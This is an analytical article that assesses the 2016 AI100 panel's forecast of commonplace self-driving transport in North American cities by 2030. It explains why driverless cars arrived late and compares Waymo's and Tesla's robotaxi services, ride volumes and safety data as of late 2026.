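# The 2016 AI100 forecast of self-driving transport in North American cities by 2030

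## What the 2016 panel predicted and how it reached the prediction

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen researchers predicted that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" in North American cities. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to publish an expert assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) about every five years for at least a century. A new Study Panel writes each report. The first panel examined eight areas of city life, including healthcare and education, and chose transport as its main example of AI quickly entering daily life. The forecast runs to 2030 and is still open, but the next panel acknowledged in 2021 that driverless cars were behind schedule.

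### The panel and its charge

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel. Most members were academics, but a few worked in industry, including Astro Teller of X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later published his own predictions with dates attached.

The Standing Committee that oversees AI100, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, set the panel's question. It considered a survey of AI's subfields and a close study of one technology before choosing life in 2030. It then narrowed the setting to large cities, and later to a typical North American city, because cities around the world differ too much for a first panel with little time. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reports that the committee asked for possible advances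 in AI over fifteen years, their potential influence on daily life in cities, and the scientific, legal and policy work needed to bring them about. The committee did not ask for probabilities, and the panel did not provide any.

The committee had expected to have several years to shape the project, but public attention to AI shortened the schedule. The panel started in the autumn of 2015 with a series of online brainstorming sessions. In February 2016 its members spent a day drafting sections together at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and they revised the drafts over the following months. An early product, Stone's *Interim Executive Summary of Study Panel Report* (2016), was ready in June for a meeting on AI between Stanford and the White House. At a last meeting in July the members chose their main messages, which appear in the margins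 of the published report and include the sentence about autonomous transport. According to Grosz and Stone, the members gave little weight to views they thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. The forecast was the committee's agreed judgement, and nothing in their account suggests that it came from a survey, a vote or a numerical model.

### Automated driving in 2016

In 2016, the word "autonomous" covered very different machines. A vehicle is driverless when software drives it and nobody on board is responsible for driving or taking over. With driver assistance, the car steers, brakes or accelerates, but a person inside remains responsible throughout. Companies developing driverless cars usually test them with a safety driver, an employee who watches the vehicle and can take control. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers on request. Its operator may also employ people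 to provide remote assistance, which usually means advising the vehicle in an unclear situation rather than steering it. Every automated vehicle has an operating area, which is the streets, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive and allow it to drive. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation, a level 4 car does all the driving within its operating area, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere.

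The AI100 panel wrote that Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles and called them "completely autonomous", with no human input needed. In the January report of its self-driving project, Google (2016) counted 1,419,672 miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and listed 55 vehicles then driving on public streets in Mountain View, California, and Austin, Texas. In this mode the software drove, but a test driver sat in the car without touching the controls. In the April report, Google (2016) explained that test drivers learned on a private track how to take back control. The company was about to hire more of them in Phoenix. Fortune (2016) reported from a filing with California regulators that Google's cars would have had 13 accidents, and been at fault in ten, if the test driver had not stepped in. Because the 1.5 million miles were driven with test drivers in the cars, they could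 not show how the cars would have done alone.

Tesla sold driver assistance, and a 2015 software update had added automatic lane changing to its existing cars. The panel described these cars as semi-autonomous, with a human driver who was supposed to stay alert. It doubted that this arrangement could last, because people who come to trust a car watch the road less and are then least reliable when they have to take over. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 had added to this concern.

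### Why the panel said "soon"

The AI100 panel based its forecast mostly on how quickly the technology had been improving. In 2004 every team failed the first Grand Challenge, a desert contest for automated vehicles run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The panel saw "speedy and surprising progress" over the next eight years, which it attributed to better sensors and machine learning. By 2016 Google and Tesla had cars on city streets, which few people in 2000 had expected. Car makers had meanwhile been adding automation gradually, with parking systems from 2003, adaptive cruise control from 2005 and lane changing in 2015. Perception software was already close to human performance on well-defined tasks such as recognising and tracking objects. The panel expected it to surpass people "in the near future", with better planning software to follow. It considered the hardware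 unfinished, but thought that once this was safe and robust enough, the vehicles might enter daily life suddenly enough to surprise the public.

Stone was blunter in an interview that same month with Holley (2016), *Peter Stone Interviewed About Future of Self-Driving Cars*. "The technology is already here," Stone said, and was fairly confident that replacing every human driver with the software of the day would immediately make the roads much safer. The obstacles were cost, public trust, legislation and insurance. Stone declined to name a year, but thought that once affordable self-driving cars were on sale, nobody would buy any other kind, much as high-definition televisions had replaced older sets.

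This reasoning is weak where it moves from individual tasks to driving as a whole. Researchers can define and score tasks such as recognising and tracking objects, but city driving also involves situations that nobody has listed in advance. In Google's report for April, one of its Austin test drivers recalled that the cars used to stop completely for an overhanging tree or a protruding bush. By then they could edge around the foliage. The panel had no way of counting how many such cases were left.

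### The claims

The transport chapter and the overview at the front of the AI100 report contain nine claims that someone could check:

1. Autonomous transport "will soon be commonplace".
2. Cars will become better drivers than people.
3. Self-driving and remotely controlled delivery vehicles and trucks will come into use.
4. In the typical North American city of 2030, flying vehicles and personal robots are "likely".
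5. Vehicles that look and work differently from those of 2016 are unlikely to be in wide use by 2030.
6. On-demand services such as Uber and Lyft "seem likely to be a major force towards self-driving cars".
7. People will act as partners to self-driving cars and drones in training, operation and evaluation, sometimes beside the machine and sometimes "virtually". Remote assistance is one form of this.
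8. City-dwellers will own fewer cars and live further from work.
9. Cities will need less parking.

The panel states these views more firmly in some parts of the report than in others. Grosz and Stone describe a document in three layers for different readers: an executive summary, a five-page overview and a detailed core. In the executive summary, the panel predicts only "more self-driving cars". It makes its boldest predictions in the overview, where traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete and "an entirely new urban organization" takes shape. In the core, the panel first repeats its flat statements about car ownership and commuting, then qualifies them. It writes that large social changes will follow if adoption is as fast as predicted and if the cars outperform human drivers. Self-driving cars "may" remove the need to own a vehicle, and "may" affect where people live and how cities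 use the space that parking now takes up.

The panel did not commit to a prediction about whether total driving would rise or fall. Empty cars on their way to the next passenger, and people's greater willingness to travel, could increase total miles. Shared cars could reduce them, especially with tolls or discounts that spread out demand. The overview's prediction that traffic jams would become obsolete is hard to reconcile with a rise in total miles. The hedged discussion is the better guide to what the panel believed because it gives reasons, but readers who stopped at the overview would have seen only the prediction about traffic jams.

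The panel wrote that a recent report predicted wide adoption of self-driving cars by 2020, citing a Business Insider article about ten million such cars. As The Drive explained in *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, Business Insider used a loose definition that included any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no driver interaction. Several Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti models on sale at the time already qualified. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars to appear in 2019, still with a person behind the wheel, and truly driverless ones to arrive in numbers only well after 2020. The panel therefore presented a count made up largely of cars with driver assistance as wide adoption of self-driving cars.

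Ten million was also a small number of cars. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018), which repeated the figure without its definition, quoted another forecast that put 247 million passenger vehicles on American roads alone in 2020. Ten million cars worldwide would equal about 4 percent of that. The error matters for the rest of the chapter because the panel made its social predictions conditional on adoption at "the predicted speed", and the ten-million forecast was the only speed it had quoted.

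### "Commonplace" and 2030

The panel never defined "commonplace". The word could mean that people see robotaxis every day, or that self-driving cars account for a large share of the miles driven in a city. A city could meet the first test many years before the second, which is much stricter. The panel also did not make clear whether a car with a safety driver counts. Its own examples of autonomous cars on city streets were Google's, which carried safety drivers, and Tesla's, which offered driver assistance. The panel conceded that nobody yet knew how much better than human drivers the cars would have to be before the public accepted them.

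The word "soon" has no date attached. In the opening paragraph of the transport chapter, 2030 appears only in the last sentence, which is about flying vehicles and personal robots. The usual summary, that the panel predicted widespread self-driving cars by 2030, combines "soon" with the report's overall fifteen-year horizon.

It is fair to treat 2030 as the outer limit of the panel's "soon", though a reader in 2016 could easily have taken the word to mean something earlier. In the overview, the panel wrote that "in a mere fifteen years" AI was "likely to transform transportation toward self-driving vehicles" in a typical North American city, with the vehicles picking up and delivering both people and packages on time. "Likely" is weaker than "will", and "toward" doesn't specify how far the change would go, but the passage is plainly about cars and 2030. The report's title also referred to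 2030, and Robohub, a robotics news site, introduced the panel as having looked ahead to that year to forecast the effects of AI on city life. Two years later, Grosz and Stone restated the prediction more weakly, writing that autonomous transport "may" soon be commonplace.

The panel thought flying vehicles were likely in cities by 2030, but it did not expect flying quadcopters, or drones that can fly, swim and drive, to become "a common means of transportation" by then. These predictions are consistent if the flying vehicles are mostly small drones carrying parcels. The panel noted that Amazon was testing drone delivery, and it expected drones to be widely available. It did not say this explicitly, though, and "flying vehicles" could also include a few passenger aircraft, so this forecast is vaguer than it needed to be.

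### Other predictions of 2015 and 2016

Several companies made bolder forecasts than the panel, whose dates were not unusually optimistic for the time. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021 and in high volume, as Electrek reported in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). BMW and Volvo were aiming for the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016), where he expected most of the company's fleet to be autonomous within five years and private car ownership to "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. Ford and Lyft were both courting investors and partners in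 this business, which is a reason to discount their dates, but they did give years by which their forecasts could be checked.

The consultancy McKinsey was more cautious, estimating in *Automotive revolution* (2016) that up to 15 percent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous once the technical and regulatory problems had been solved. Because cars stay in use for many years, people would still drive most of the cars on the road in 2030 even if sales reached that level. If "commonplace" means a large share of traffic, the panel predicted much faster adoption than McKinsey did.

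In April 2016, Dubai's government announced a target of making a quarter of all trips in the city driverless by 2030 (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves Dubai strategy for smart self-driving transport*, 2016). The target is less ambitious than it sounds because it includes trains. In *Dubai on track to achieve driverless mobility by 2030* (2017), the city's transport authority, RTA, reported that the driverless metro accounted for 8.8 percent of journeys in 2016. It expected the metro's share to reach 12.2 percent by 2030, with autonomous buses adding 6.4 percent. That leaves between 6 and 7 percent of journeys for cars and everything else.

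The most cautious forecast came from Chris Urmson, the technical lead of Google's self-driving car project. He told an audience in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on where people lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). The range was wide largely because operating areas differ. Mountain View and Austin have no snow and little rain, according to Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*, and Urmson expected places with harsher climates to wait longer. The AI100 panel's forecast was for a single "typical" North American city and did not account for weather.

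## Why driverless cars came later than the panel expected

The AI100 panel expected perception software to surpass people, planning software to catch up, and the public to adopt the cars soon afterwards. Perception did improve, but cars that could recognise a pedestrian or a truck still had trouble handling unusual scenes and predicting what other people would do. Developers also had no quick way to prove that a car was safe enough, and several gave up before they had a business.

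### Rare situations and other road users

In the mid-2010s, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. When deaths are this infrequent, even rare situations can greatly affect the death rate. Suppose an unusual situation comes up once every million miles, and a driverless car handles it so badly that someone dies one time in a hundred. That situation alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, almost as many as human drivers cause in all situations combined. Google's test cars had driven 1.4 million miles by January 2016, so on average they would have encountered it about once.

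Engineers call such rare cases the long tail. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the 2016 panel, wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) that both the long tail and "some pretty common aspects of normal driving" in cities and on freeways had delayed driverless cars. A shuttle trial in Providence, Rhode Island, had trouble in common conditions too. According to notes in the second AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), attendants frequently took over the driving, especially for left turns in traffic. Drizzle or a hardware failure often left the vehicle unable to sense its surroundings.

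Other situations are difficult because they affect every car at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it had not prepared for so many. Requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked busy intersections (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

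People also drive partly by guessing what others will do. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, doubted that software based purely on learning would acquire this skill, and called companies that relied on such software "a big unproven bet". He later saw an example outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out beyond its side, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way each time. He thought a human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo turned round only after a long wait, and he inferred that a remote worker had stepped in. The incident shows that the problem remained after years of commercial service, though not how often it occurs.

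A similar weakness had contributed to a death on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber's developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and brake when necessary, was looking at a phone. The AI100 panel had warned in 2016 that people who trust a car stop watching the road.

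### Proving that the cars are safe

Even a car that handled all of this well would have needed an enormous number of miles to prove it. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

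At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *m* is about 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the same figure in *Driving to Safety* in April 2016, five months before the AI100 report. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

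A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles, less than 1 percent of that distance. A fleet with the human death rate would have a 98 percent chance of driving 1.5 million miles without killing anyone, so the lack of deaths in Google's testing was almost no evidence that its cars were less likely to kill people than human drivers were.

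A good car can also easily fail the test. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it takes about 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the precision people would want before replacing human drivers everywhere.

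These figures hold only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. Developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. *Autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road*, in Actuarial Review, raised this problem for insurers, who need to know whether the cars in a data set run current software. The operating area also matters. 275 million miles on wide, dry suburban streets would not prove much about a snowy city. Developers can get evidence sooner by counting injuries or minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths, but they then have to assume that a car with fewer small crashes will also have fewer fatal ones.

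No American regulator required 275 million miles of driving before letting the cars carry passengers, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in October 2020, long before its cars had driven that far. But the statistics help to explain why expansion was slow. A company that could not prove its cars safe in advance had good reason to begin with a few cars on easy streets, and a single bad crash could undo years of work because there was too little other evidence about safety to weigh against it.

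### Cost and the companies that withdrew

The main commercial attraction of a robotaxi is that nobody has to pay a driver, but the early services employed more people per car than a taxi firm does. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began testing what it called fully driverless cars in San Francisco in December 2020, it put an employee in the passenger seat of each one and had another monitor the car remotely. Waymo aimed to reach 100 rides a week in its Phoenix suburb by the end of that year, and would not say whether each remote overseer was responsible for more than one car. Brooks collected these details to argue that a profitable service was still far off, and the numbers he gives clearly support this.

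Several large backers decided not to wait for driverless cars. In December 2020 Uber gave its self-driving unit and $400 million to Aurora, another developer, in return for a large stake in Aurora. Brooks called this a sale for minus $400 million, which leaves out the stake. Lyft sold its own unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021 for about $550 million. In October 2022 Argo AI closed after Ford and Volkswagen, its main owners, stopped funding it. Ford had been counting on Argo for the driverless ride-hailing car it had promised for 2021. Ford moved its effort to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

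Cruise got further than any of these. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Officials had other complaints by then, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) mentioned traffic jams and interference with emergency crews as well as injuries. It described driverless taxis in general as ordered off the streets, but the order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating in the city.

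GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money the business would need to grow and the increasing competition. The crash was the immediate setback, but Waymo kept operating in the same city, which suggests that Cruise's handling of the crash and GM's limited patience mattered at least as much as the state of the technology. Brooks points out that large corporations fully or partly owned all three companies that have run uncrewed taxi services in the United States: GM owned Cruise, Google's parent Waymo, and Amazon Zoox. The 2016 panel mentioned cost only in passing as an obstacle to adoption, and did not consider how few companies could afford a decade of losses.

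### What the later AI100 panels wrote

The second AI100 panel wrote in its September 2021 report that the optimistic predictions of five years earlier about fully autonomous driving "have failed to materialize" (*SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*). The panel said the reasons might be complicated, but singled out the need for exceptional safety in complex physical surroundings, which had made the problem harder and more expensive than people had expected. It noted that autonomous vehicles were operating in Phoenix, where the weather and driving conditions are unusually easy, and in an area outside Beijing. The Beijing service was not fully driverless by a strict standard, because remote drivers could take over through a fast mobile connection.

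An appendix to the report contains the panel's notes on individual phrases from 2016. The panel called the 2016 prediction of wide adoption by 2020 "overly optimistic, in retrospect". Next to the word "suddenly", it wrote that it now expected taxis and delivery vehicles to arrive gradually, in different cities and at different scales. It compared the change to the slow move to flat-screen televisions rather than the quick one to smartphones. Peter Stone had used televisions in 2016 to illustrate how completely self-driving cars would take over, so the two panels may have expected a similar end point, though they differed about the speed.

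The later panel also noted quick progress in driver assistance. Blind-spot detection was available in 30 percent of new cars in 2016 and 90 percent by 2021. The panel shared the 2016 panel's doubts about semi-autonomous cars, observing that three Tesla drivers had died while using Autopilot in collisions that an alert person would easily have seen coming. It treated the 2016 line about parking problems becoming obsolete as a possible case of "techno-solutionism", the habit of seeing technology as a cure for everything. It was more generous about the claim that people might no longer need to own cars, suggesting that the long-term effects could still be significant.

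These notes are a friendly review, because Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who led the work on them, had also served on the 2016 panel, and Stone chaired the committee that oversaw the new report. Even so, the new report's panel conceded that driverless cars were arriving more slowly than expected, though it did not declare the 2030 forecast wrong. Its note on "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" cites a prediction by Brooks that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028, and adds that this was "potentially before the 2030 purview of the 2016 report". That gives little reason for hope, because Brooks had named the earliest date he thought possible and had not said that it would happen by 2030.

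The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel's 12 main takeaways, reproduced in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), deal with generative AI, science, investment, cybersecurity, warfare and governance. None of them mentions self-driving cars or transport. In 2016 the first panel had made transport its leading example of AI in daily life.

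Driverless cars had made considerable progress since 2021, so the omission should not be read as a judgment on them. Earlier the same year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that began as an offshoot of AI100, said that autonomous vehicles had reached "mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records". The report was comparing them with other robots, most of which still struggled outside controlled settings, so "mass-scale" is relative.

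### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, with dates, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He wanted to slow down what he saw as irrational expectations. Most of the entries give a year before which something will not happen, and a few also give a year by which it will. The main ones about driverless cars in American cities are these:

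| Prediction | Date | Brooks's later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Correct |
| First freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | Too optimistic, since nobody was working on one |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, declared in the summer of 2026, ahead of the date |
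| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Earliest date safe, latest in "grave danger" |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere a passenger likes, within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this but has people in the loop |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | Not before 2035 | Still open |

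His 2021 scorecard gives 2022 for the first of these, while later ones give 2021.

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. He also checked 20 forecasts by industry executives that he had saved in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His record is good compared with the industry's, but he scored it himself, and "not before" predictions are easier to get right than the executives' were. Someone who expected nothing to happen for a century would also score well on them.

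Brooks's most interesting wrong prediction was the reserved lane. He had assumed that companies would start with easier forms of automation, such as lanes with equipment to guide the cars, or garages where cars park themselves. An American consortium had worked on automated highways in the 1990s. Brooks thinks the hope of full self-driving drew everyone away from such projects and so delayed achievable safety improvements. He may be right about freeways, but guided lanes would have done little for the city trips that the AI100 panel had in mind.

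Most of Brooks's verdicts depend on what counts as self-driving. In 2022 he wrote that in 2018 the term had meant a car with no one ready to take over from a front seat, following in another car, or helping from a company office. By this definition, a Waymo that gets advice from a remote worker is not self-driving, even if its front seats are empty. Brooks argues that the companies had promised cars that met this definition, and that the cost of remote staff reduces the savings from removing the driver.

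The commenter bhelkey disputed this in calvinfo's Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, accusing Brooks of "rules lawyering" to make his predictions come out right. The commenter noted that in California in 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles for each disengagement (when a person takes over from the software), and Zoox's drove about 28,000. Another commenter replied that these counts leave out remote help, whose frequency the companies keep secret. In response, bhelkey partly gave way and agreed that a car needing help every 10 or 20 minutes would not be level 4.

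The stronger objection is that Brooks's rule against having anyone in the loop is stricter than level 4 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard, which he says he had in mind in 2018. Under that standard, a level 4 car may receive advice from a remote person and still be driving itself, provided that the person does not steer or brake. Brooks's point about cost still holds, because remote staff have to be paid however the standard classifies them, but his definition is too strict as a test of whether a car drives itself.

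Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026) that he would now count services like Waymo's towards his 50-city prediction, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. He still declared the prediction correct. Waymo had been in five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and he did not believe it could then grow fivefold in a year. He did not make the same concession for his 2032 prediction, about taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes. Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. His one complaint unrelated to remote staff is that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely drop him right at his house. If that is a minor shortcoming, his 2032 prediction was too pessimistic.

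## Driverless taxis in North American cities: numbers and safety

Waymo had driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025. By the end of October 2026 it had them in 15, with 15 more American cities "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Tesla runs a smaller service. Robotaxis are already an ordinary sight in San Francisco, but driverless cars account for less than one in every 10,000 miles driven across the United States.

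### The services at the end of 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week with nobody from the company on board (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Its fleet numbers about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company opens cities in stages. At the start of September, it began admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa who had signed up in advance (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and from 14 October anyone with the app could hail a car.

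Waymo keeps its fleet sizes in each city to itself. Bloomberg estimated them in September, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed the estimates, here converted from square kilometres:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Operating area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 345 |
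| Austin | over 300 | over 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 58 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |

In late October, Waymo expanded its robotaxi coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Riders in Austin and Atlanta book the cars through Uber. The AI100 panel expected on-demand services to be "a major force towards self-driving cars". Uber's role is a weaker version of this, since it gave up its own self-driving cars and now supplies customers for Waymo's.

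Tesla runs driverless taxis in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, 19 November). It also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with drivers supervising. Most of its cars are ordinary Model Ys. In Austin and Dallas it also uses the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The service can have few cars elsewhere. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, counted 34 in the whole of an enlarged Houston area.

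Mileage gives a better comparison of the two companies than the number of cities. In Tesla's best week up to late October, its cars drove 558,000 miles with no safety monitor aboard, most of them in Austin. Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week from April to June. Lambert (2026) pointed this out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, after Elon Musk said that the race "was never a real contest". Musk was responding to a chart that covered only Austin and compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's spring average.

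Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose vehicle has no steering wheel, began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in part of San Francisco two months later. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo was the only company with a state permit to deploy driverless cars commercially.

The panel wrote about North American cities, but neither Waymo nor Tesla has a driverless service in Canada or Mexico. Waymo plans to expand abroad first in London and Tokyo. New York and Chicago have no public driverless service either. New York State has required a licensed person in the driver's seat, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City because the legislature would not support it. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a little over half of Waymo's number late that year.

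### How close this is to "commonplace"

San Francisco comes closest to the panel's forecast. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to an analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If Waymo's rides are distributed across the state in the same way as its cars, about 200,000 of these were in the Bay Area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority estimated in 2017 that Uber and Lyft made about 170,000 trips within the city on a typical weekday, or roughly 1.2 million a week. Waymo's Bay Area rides would equal about a sixth of that weekly total. This estimate is rough because the Uber and Lyft figure is old and some of Waymo's Bay Area rides take place outside the city. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a quarter.

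The national share is far smaller. Waymo's California trips averaged 4.25 miles with a passenger aboard in the third quarter. Applying that length to all its rides gives:

500,000 rides × 52 weeks × 4.25 miles ≈ 110 million miles a year

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion vehicle miles a year, so Waymo's passenger trips make up about 0.0033 percent of the total, or one mile in 30,000. Adding the miles driven by Tesla's cars and by empty Waymo cars, at the weekly rates above, raises the share to about 0.007 percent.

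The number of doublings between a present share *s* and a target share *t* is log₂(*t*/*s*). From early December 2026 there are about 37 months to the start of 2030 and 49 to the end. Starting from 0.0033 percent, the required pace is:

| Target share of US vehicle miles | Doublings needed | Doubling time to reach it by the start of 2030 | Doubling time to reach it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
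| 1 percent | 8.2 | 4.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 percent | 11.5 | 3.2 months | 4.2 months |

Starting from 0.007 percent saves only about one doubling.

The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December, a doubling time of about nine months. Growth then slowed. California's September figure was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, a doubling time of about 20 months. If Waymo kept growing at California's recent pace, its national share would still be below 0.02 percent at the end of 2030. At the 2025 pace, it would be about 0.15 percent.

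Tesla is growing faster from a much lower base. Its robotaxis had driven a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The 558,000-mile week followed in October. A few months of rapid growth in a new service are poor evidence about the next four years, but Tesla builds its own cars and could add them faster than Waymo has.

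### What limits growth

DiMauro reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months means doubling every six months. Waymo would have to keep up that pace for three more years to reach 1 percent of US miles by the end of 2030, which would take about 1.2 million robotaxis at today's number of rides per car.

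In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Its cars had no rider for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new territory, or that an interruption to freeway service may have left cars badly distributed. If demand is the main reason, Waymo's rides will grow more slowly than its planned fleet.

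The business also loses a lot of money. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's own loss, but its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Investors are still funding Waymo's expansion. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

Regulatory approval takes time in some states. On 28 January 2026 Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) to approve a larger service area and its new Ojai van, and the commission agreed on 14 August. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also had to approve both changes. Kothari attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation there.

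Weather may limit the companies more as they move north. Denver is the only city in the table with regularly snowy winters. Waymo opened there in September with a few dozen cars, and its first winter of public service in the city has just begun.

### Whether the cars drive better than people

Waymo's own crash comparison is the largest available. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports these reductions relative to human drivers in comparable conditions, as Nusca relates:

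| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 95 percent |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 percent |

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown. This matters because early results came from a few places where driving was easy.

Chance affects the results for serious crashes most because they are rare. Suppose Waymo had three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. The reduction would be 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 85 to 99 percent. Even an 85 percent reduction would be large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Waymo's result. Errors in how Waymo is compared with human drivers are a bigger concern.

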